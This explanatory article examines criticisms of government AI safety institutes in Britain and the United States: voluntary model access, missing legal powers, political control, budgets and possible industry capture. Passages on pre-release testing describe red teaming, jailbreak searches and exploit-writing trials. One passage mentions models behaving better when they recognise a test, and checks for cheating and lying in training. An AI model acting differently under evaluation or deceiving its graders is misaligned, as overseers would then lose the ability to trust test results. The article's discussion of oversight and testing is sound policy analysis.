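# Criticisms of AI safety institutes: voluntary access, independence and limited powers

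## What AI safety institutes do and how they differ from a licensing authority

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without regulatory powers. Britain and the United States created the first two in November 2023. The institutes focus mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies can build such models, and government testers usually see them before the public does because the developer has agreed to show them. This arrangement is called voluntary access, and the developer may refuse or withdraw it.

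Under licensing, by contrast, a developer needs a public authority's permission to train or release a model, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine.

### Founding, renaming and imitation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK institute in October 2023 and launched it a week later at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which his government had formed that spring. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Andy Burnham's government dissolved the institute's parent department in July 2026 and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

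The American body has had three names. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though he also said the centre would keep commercial systems secure. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) traces the phrase to the president, who ordered the whole executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

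Other governments quickly copied the idea. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and a group of governments agreed to form an international network at a summit in Seoul that May. Canada and South Korea founded institutes in November 2024, France followed in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British and American institutes and the network have now all dropped "safety" from their names.

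One member of that network, the European Union's AI Office, differs from the others because it enforces part of a statute, the AI Act. It can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and call for corrective measures, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. This oversight is compulsory, but it is not licensing, because a developer does not need the Office's permission to launch a model.

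### What testers do before a launch

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by staff at the UK's AI Security Institute during the institute's first year, describes their methods. They chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and conceded that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

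The cheapest tests are automated. Testers put a large set of questions to the model, for instance on chemistry, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Agent tests go further by giving the model tools and a task with many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden token, so scoring only requires checking whether it found the token. In expert red teaming, specialists spend long sessions trying to extract dangerous help from the model or get round its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with only existing tools such as internet search. Of these tests, uplift studies come closest to measuring what a government cares about, which is how much the model adds to what a malicious person could already do. But they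 are slow, and no institute can run one for every danger.

Time is short before a launch, so the UK institute planned its work in tiers. The first tier is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. A worrying result triggers a second tier of manual probing and some red teaming, which takes another one to two weeks. A third tier, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks. The institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards.

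Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one. When testers fail to draw out an ability, the model may not have it, or they may have used the wrong prompts, too few tools or too little time. For this reason, the institute decided early on that the science was "too nascent" to certify any system as safe. The methods are still not fully settled. NIST, for example, is taking public comment until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

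### What an access agreement covers

In May 2026 the US centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024. The centre had renegotiated those two to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the older partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do, often without legally binding them.

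NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the agreements. Government evaluators may test a model before and after release, and the two sides share information and do research together. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join in. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

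Developers also frequently give testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who has only that version learns how well the refusals work and much less about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Any customer can buy the ordinary version after launch, but the version with weaker safeguards has to come from the developer. Open-weight models are the exception, since their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and alter. The US centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026, when it was too late for pre-release testing.

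The company decides whether to sign an agreement, and in practice it also decides which version to submit and how long before launch. Most importantly, it decides what to do about the findings. In its announcement, NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements". The improvements are indeed voluntary, because the announcement contains no duty to fix a fault, no right for the centre to delay a launch and no penalty for ignoring the centre.

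### Four powers that people run together

Calls to "give the institutes teeth" can mean quite different things. A government might want the power:

1. to obtain a model, by making a developer provide access before release;
2. to demand information, such as internal test results or reports of accidents;
3. to set conditions on release, for example stronger filters or a first launch to vetted customers only;
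4. to forbid release.

A body can hold the first two powers without having any authority over a launch. It can also hold the fourth without running a licensing system, if the law lets developers launch models unless the body blocks a particular one.

Neither the UK institute nor the US centre holds any of the four powers in its own right. The best recent source on Britain is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee praised the institute's work but stated that it "is not a regulator". It listed several gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Ministers had by then proposed a change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government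 amendment to a cyber security bill that would allow officials to inspect AI companies, require tests and impose sanctions.

The US centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers and help for industry in writing "voluntary standards". In June 2026 the centre had no statute of its own, though Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill to put it into law. Such a statute prevents a minister from abolishing a body at will, but does not necessarily give the body power to compel companies to do anything.

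Voluntary testing can become de facto licensing, in which developers need government approval in practice though no law requires it. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that the order's review windows and other mechanisms could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A company that sells to the government, or fears its displeasure, may decide that skipping a voluntary review is too risky.

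### A hazard found ten days before launch

Suppose that ten days before a developer plans to launch a model, a government tester finds that a simple trick defeats its safeguards. The model then gives competent help with making a dangerous pathogen.

Under a voluntary agreement, the tester tells the company about the finding at once. Both will want to know how solid it is, but on the UK institute's early timetable a second tier of tests would finish between the 17th and the 24th, and full red teaming would run well past the launch on the 20th. The company therefore has to decide on incomplete evidence. It may postpone the launch, patch the flaw and launch before outsiders have time to check the patch properly, or conclude that the tester has overstated the danger and launch the model unchanged. The tester can argue with the company and warn ministers, who can telephone the chief executive.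 It can also publish the finding if the agreement's confidentiality terms allow. Any of these might work, since few companies want to be known for launching over a government's warning about a pathogen. But if the company holds firm, the model launches on schedule, and a tester that has embarrassed the company may get later or more limited access to its next model.

Under licensing, the developer cannot count on launching on the 20th, because it has applied for permission but not yet received it. The finding goes to an official who can refuse the licence, grant it with conditions, or delay the release and ask for more evidence. The developer can dispute the finding and, in most legal systems, appeal to a court. If it launches without a licence, it breaks the law.

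A voluntary system and a licensing system could use the same tests and testers. If no agreement is reached, however, the developer can release the model under a voluntary system but not under a licensing system. A voluntary system can therefore expose the public to a real hazard because the evidence came a week late. A licensing system can hold back a harmless and useful model for weeks because of a false alarm, and the institute itself rated its quickest tests as low in accuracy. A licensing official, unlike a tester, also needs a settled line between acceptable and unacceptable danger. Britain has not drawn one; the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing definitions of harm and risk thresholds first among the gaps it identified.

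A power to block launches, without a licensing requirement, would fall between the two. The government could block the launch, but before the 20th officials would have to assemble a case that would survive a legal challenge.

### Capture by industry and control by politicians

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The term fits the institutes a little loosely, because they have no rules to relax. A captured institute would show it more subtly, by avoiding tests likely to embarrass a company, softening its reports or keeping them private. This can happen without corruption. Staff may come from the companies and expect to return to them, and an institute that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a standing reason not to offend it.

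Political control is a different threat to independence from capture by companies. Ministers or a president decide who leads the body, what it studies and what it may publish, and their decisions may go against the companies' wishes as easily as in their favour. Collin Burns's brief tenure as director of the US centre shows why the two threats should be distinguished. His appointment invites suspicion of capture because he had worked for Anthropic. Axios said he was reportedly pushed out after four days, which invites suspicion of political control.

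Political direction and industry interests can also coincide. One of the US centre's official tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Appointees of elected politicians assigned that task, so it does not prove that industry has captured the centre, but a trade association might have asked for the same thing.

Critics argue that the institutes cannot be relied on when a company and the public want different things. They say the institutes have little money, doubtful independence and no power to stop a release, and can test only with the companies' permission, as the interruption of British access in 2026 showed. Defenders reply that governments must understand the technology before they can write sound rules for it, and that voluntary testing is how they learn, which is in line with the AI Security Institute's own account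 of its purpose.

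## Britain: testing that depends on the companies' consent

### Criticism and access in 2024

Critics attacked voluntary access within a year of the UK institute's launch. Leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to early access. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch that June, and OpenAI gave it access to an early version of its o1 model in September.

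The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued against voluntary testing the same year. Its researchers had reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 specialists, including some who worked at AI companies. They argued that a tester who needs the company's permission examines only what the company chooses to show. They also objected that the UK institute could not stop the release of a model it found unsafe, and they wanted the missing powers written into law.

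The companies at first weakened the critics' case on access by letting the UK institute test their models. As late as July 2026, Anthropic credited the institute with testing Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. OpenAI included two sets of British evaluations in its safety report on GPT-5.6. One covered alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, and the other covered how well overseers can monitor it.

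### The interruption of September and October 2026

The one warning had come in June, when the American government briefly barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the Commerce Department feared people could bypass the models' safeguards.

Anthropic launched the successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute while giving similar American organisations access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations"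 and promised to work with the American government on wider access. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

Jones (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, that same week. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so Britain still had access to at least one dangerous American model. Even so, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

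On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

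The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security concern is reasonable for models that are not yet widely available, because a government has cause to fix its own software before more people get hold of a model that is very good at finding flaws. But for models on general release, the request restricted British government scientists and not customers. The claim of a settled policy is harder to judge, because it fits the British tests of July and early September only if American testers had always gone first, and the official did not say that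 they had.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated the Telegraph's explanation that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. The restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic.

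*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before the first report, and Mythos 5.1 had gone to American organisations more than three weeks earlier.

### Which models the institute missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the UK institute indisputably lacked access to. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this, and Anthropic's own description of the launch also suggests it.

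The evidence for the White House request is also fairly strong, although everyone who confirmed it did so anonymously. A British official backed up Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day, so sources in both governments have confirmed it.

The two companies' handling of the models of 22 September is much less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second Anthropic model withheld within a month, but he relied on press reports, and neither company had answered his questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that external evaluators, "including" Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. It doesn't name the UK institute, which may mean that the institute was not among them, but the word "including" implies that the list may be incomplete.

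| Model | Released | Did the UK institute test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Yes | The developer credits the institute |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Yes | The developer lists the institute's evaluations |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | The institute's director acknowledged it |
| Astra | 3 September 2026 | Probably | A press account puts the tests in the week of release |
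| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not | Press reports, which Anthropic has not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear | The reported request, with no word from OpenAI on whether it complied |

It is also unclear who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British. Butcher wrote that the White House order prompted Anthropic's restriction. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. Anthropic may instead have made the decision itself, perhaps with the June export restrictions in mind.

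If Anthropic made the choice, the episode supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about relying on company goodwill. If the White House made it, the episode shows that goodwill is not enough, because a willing company may still have to please its own government. The UK institute had no legal remedy in either case.

### What else consent decides

A company that does grant access still settles several things that affect how much testers can learn.

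Which version of the model the UK institute can test probably matters most. Fable 5.1 has the same weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) as Mythos 5.1 and went on general release, so the institute could have used the underlying model as any customer could. But it would have learned little about the model's cyber skills that way, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers when Fable 5.1's filters flag a cyber request. As a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as the older model on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

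The results are very different with the safeguards off. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in a version of the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the figures overstate what the model could do to a real user. Even so, a tester with only the public version could not have measured this ability. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but it chooses who gets them.

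Time is another limit. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before launch and tested its capabilities on five tasks. Under the UK institute's early timetable, that period would be too short for full red teaming.

Testers may also need to know how the developer trained the model. A model trained on questions like those in the test will score too well, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees pointed out in 2024. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's staff searched the Mythos 5.1 training data for signs that the model was aware of being graded, and for cheating and lying in its training exercises. Outsiders can't repeat that check unless the company gives them access to its records. Anthropic publishes only a general description of the data, as a mix of public web pages,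 public and private datasets, and material that other models generated.

Finally, a company can bargain over publication. METR (2026) disclosed that it wrote the first draft of its Opus 5.5 summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final wording. But a reader can't tell what changed between the drafts. The UK institute's terms may be different, and it has published some pointed findings. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports one of them, that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that comparison, so the institute's need for access has not always kept it quiet.

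### The case for expertise before rules

Defenders of the UK institute base their argument on the order in which a government should do things, and don't usually claim that voluntary access is ideal.

The case against binding rules starts with the immaturity of the standards. A binding rule needs a threshold, measured by a test that people trust. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, for example, a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its own thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had begun to score near the top of the test and the people they were trying to influence were simulated. If a law had tied release to that threshold, the regulator would have had to either block a model based on a test that its designers distrusted or accept the company's explanation.

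Governments also need their own scientists. A ministry with nobody who can design a better test will probably borrow the companies' tests and thresholds. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all work on research, standards and cooperation. They also listed the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of such institutes. On this account, an institute builds the knowledge that a later regulator will need.

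Finally, a company that risks a fine or a blocked launch has reason to disclose the minimum and to send every answer through its lawyers. It can be franker with a body that can't punish it, and may hand over unfinished models or admit that a safeguard is weak. The Tony Blair Institute, a think-tank that the former prime minister founded, took a similar line in its paper on UK legislation, which favoured a narrow law and a technical institute separate from any regulator. There is a precedent in American aviation, where pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

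The immaturity of standards is a good reason not to write release thresholds into law yet, but it doesn't justify letting a company refuse access, since officials can ask for a model and test it without a threshold. The need for government scientists is an argument against voluntary access, because scientists who can't count on seeing the newest models will fall behind. Only the argument from candour favours consent itself. In aviation, though, NASA's reporting scheme operates alongside a separate regulator with the power to ground aircraft.

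There is some evidence that legal duties and openness can go together. Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet obligations such as California's transparency law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. These evaluators test versions of its models that have had harmlessness training, versions that have not, or both. So the company already arranges some of its most revealing outside tests within a legal compliance programme. This is an imperfect test of the candour argument, because Anthropic still picks the evaluators and might be less open with an inspector it had not chosen.

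### What the UK institute achieved, and what it needed consent for

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective". They point to the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in frontier models before release, the evaluation software it built, which others have adopted, and the technical specialists it recruited into government at below private-sector salaries.

Of the institute's achievements, finding the vulnerabilities depended most on access. A legal duty to provide models would preserve that access and would have given the institute a claim to Mythos 5.1, though it would have been hard to enforce against an American company backed by the White House. The institute might lose some informal help under such a duty. Engineers save testers days of work by explaining how a filter works or staying on a call while testers try to break it, and a law can't easily make them do so willingly.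 But companies would still have a reason to help, because they learn about flaws from the tests before attackers find them.

It is hard to say how much finding the dozens of vulnerabilities improved safety, because the count doesn't measure how serious they were or how many the companies fixed, and other testers might have found some of them. Anthropic also hires contractors to attack its safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. Such contractors make it easier for a company to do without the British institute, because it can still advertise outside testing, although the contractors work for the developer while the institute works for a government.

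Inspect, the UK institute's open-source framework for building and running evaluations, needed much less from the companies. The institute's engineers could have built most of it with models already on the market, although early work with unreleased models presumably helped them see which features they needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Neither a legal duty nor another interruption like the one in September would threaten it.

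A statutory right of access to models could help or hurt recruitment. Researchers who accept a pay cut may do so partly for the chance to examine models that few others outside the companies have seen, and a statutory right would make that access more dependable. But it might also turn some of the work into inspection, with more procedure and less research, which could put off the same people. A separate regulator could handle enforcement and leave the testing to the scientists.

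Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the interruption that the institute should rely less on early access and put more effort into research on international AI safety and into Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for other organisations. Inspect could become the industry's common tool, and the institute could help set the requirements that firms must meet before they assess AI for critical national infrastructure. American officials could not interrupt this work, but it would not show British ministers, before release, what the next model like Mythos can do.

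## Staff, money and political control: how independent the institutes are

The US centre kept testing new models while the UK institute struggled to get access to them. The US centre's difficulties in 2026 came from its own government. It lost two directors between April and July, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model reports. Two former officials said that by November its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

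### The US centre's year

The White House removed Collin Burns in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Some in the administration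 thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican Party, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role in testing, but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure models.

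Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce Department official said the appointment was interim from the start. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men. There is good evidence that Burns was ousted, but the evidence for Fall is thin, since the Transformer article Khanna cites describes him as still running the centre. Commerce officials had expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was still filling in.

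According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported on 12 October that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited those two to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to AI policymakers.

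*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, may describe the same arrangement. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but sent a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and "continued U.S. leadership".

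The centre never had much formal independence to lose, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, renamed it and set its tasks. The new reporting line shortens the chain of command, which could help the centre as well as harm it. The centre appears to have tested at least one of two Anthropic models days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Staff who work beside the president's advisers may have more influence, and perhaps more money.

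Critics fear that the same closeness will lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press reported this fear, but no cases of officials doing so. But the halt in publication makes the fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't compare the centre's findings with what officials later said.

### What the centre still publishes

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, appeared a month after the reported halt. Two weeks later, the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes later work on GLM-5.3 and guidance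 on handling incidents during AI training.

The recent entries include no full reports on American models, but such reports were already rare. The last one listed appears to be a joint evaluation with the UK institute from before the centre was first renamed in 2025. Most of the 40-odd evaluations the centre had completed by May were already not public before anyone ordered a halt.

American models still appear in the reports on Chinese ones, for comparison. ExploitBench, for example, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The centre also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested. Readers can learn something about American models from these comparisons, but only on the questions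 the centre chose for a Chinese rival.

In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also complained, citing press reports, that the latest evaluations no longer covered these topics, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. American developers are unlikely to have asked for that omission, since evidence of censorship in a rival's product helps them. A change in political or research priorities is a more likely cause.

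There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. A blanket pause on reports protects those details but also withholds findings that could be safely published. In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a more selective approach in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The company and an oversight body would receive the full findings, while the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The proposal covers licensed private evaluators and draws on practice in fields such as finance and public health, but a government tester could publish the same kind of statement.

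### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, the same ceiling it set for the institute's first budget in fiscal 2024, so the body has been short of money since it began. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

The UK institute has almost six times as much money as the American one and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's count in July. The Associated Press put the American budget lower, at one-eighth of the British one, because it left out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. They also imply that the UK institute has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing power and outside research as well as on salaries.

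The House bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called that sum "insufficient". At the committee's meeting in June he proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but he withdrew both amendments. Roll Call quoted him admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, a House rule also kept the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since an authorisation only permits spending.

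Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected that $20 million would let the centre do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill may help more by making the centre stable, which would make recruitment easier. It also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. But a bigger budget or a move would not by itself stop an official from ordering the centre not to publish, so Congress would have to protect publication explicitly.

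Leading AI developers spend billions of dollars a year. The American centre's budget is tiny by comparison, and the British one is small too. This gap is weak evidence that government testing is inadequate, although critics often treat it as proof. Most of the companies' money goes on building models and running them for customers, which testers don't do, just as a car-safety agency can crash-test a car without the budget to design one. The budget a tester needs depends on how many models it must examine, for how many dangers, and how long each test takes.

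The joint test of Kimi K3 included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model ten attempts and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each, or up to a billion tokens for the whole exercise. Such testing costs little compared with training a frontier model, but the cost will rise as models take on longer tasks, and a flat appropriation will then buy fewer tests.

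Better evidence of inadequacy would be a list of models the testers had to skip, dangers they could not examine, or models released before they had finished testing. The Kimi K3 assessment contains a small example. Its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models. However, the testers attributed their limited selection of tests to how the model was hosted, which more money might not have changed.

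### Looking for signs of industry capture

Critics who suspect that AI companies have captured the institutes usually point first to staff. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Jade Leung, who is the UK institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI, also worked there. Such careers show that favouritism is possible, but no tester at either body is publicly known to have graded a former employer more gently than its competitors, or to have softened a finding and then taken a job with the company concerned.

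The usual explanation for hiring from the industry is a shortage of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. A government that refused to recruit from the industry would have few candidates left who knew how to test a frontier model. It can find some elsewhere. The UK institute, for example, appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in September 2025. For staff who do come from the industry, Kalkar and colleagues recommend expecting bias and managing it, as forensic laboratories have learned to do. An institute could, for instance, keep a company's recent employees away from tests of that company's models. Burns's industry background seems to have worked against him.

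Since 2025, the US centre has reported most fully on open-weight models from China. This could be because institutes that depend on access are gentler with companies that can withdraw their models, which developers of open-weight models can't do. Political direction could explain the pattern equally well, since the AI Action Plan directed the centre to study Chinese models and the White House reportedly ordered it to stop publishing. Publication patterns alone can't separate the two explanations.

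In October 2026, after one of its own tests had gone wrong, the UK institute published unfavourable findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Its access to new American models had earlier been interrupted. Publishing the findings is better evidence of independence than any policy statement, because the institute stood to lose something by doing it. But the institute also had its own conduct to explain, so the episode doesn't prove that it would volunteer a damaging result from a routine test.

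Shared ideas could also lead to capture, even if nobody at an institute fears losing access or hopes for a company job. Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators share social networks and views about AI risk with company employees. This risks a "monoculture" in which nobody asks questions that the companies have not already thought of. Kalkar and colleagues object in particular to the focus on catastrophes that the most advanced models could cause. They want evaluators to also examine how organisations use AI in ordinary decisions, such as screening job applicants.

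Both institutes concentrate on severe dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the institutes had ignored well-documented harms because the companies' safety policies omitted them. The focus could have other causes, since governments worried about these weapons long before AI companies existed and other regulators already handle discrimination in hiring. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the question, because they work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation and could benefit from a wider market for it. That is no reason to reject their warning about shared assumptions, but the warning is hard to test because the people best placed to do so hold the same assumptions.

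Lobbying is the most visible route for industry influence. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger US centre about a week before the reports of the publication halt. A developer might want this for selfish reasons, because a cooperative federal tester is an attractive alternative to binding laws in many states. Obernolte has co-written a draft law that would give the centre a basis in statute and limit states' power to regulate AI. NIST has described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems, which makes it an obvious target for lobbying.

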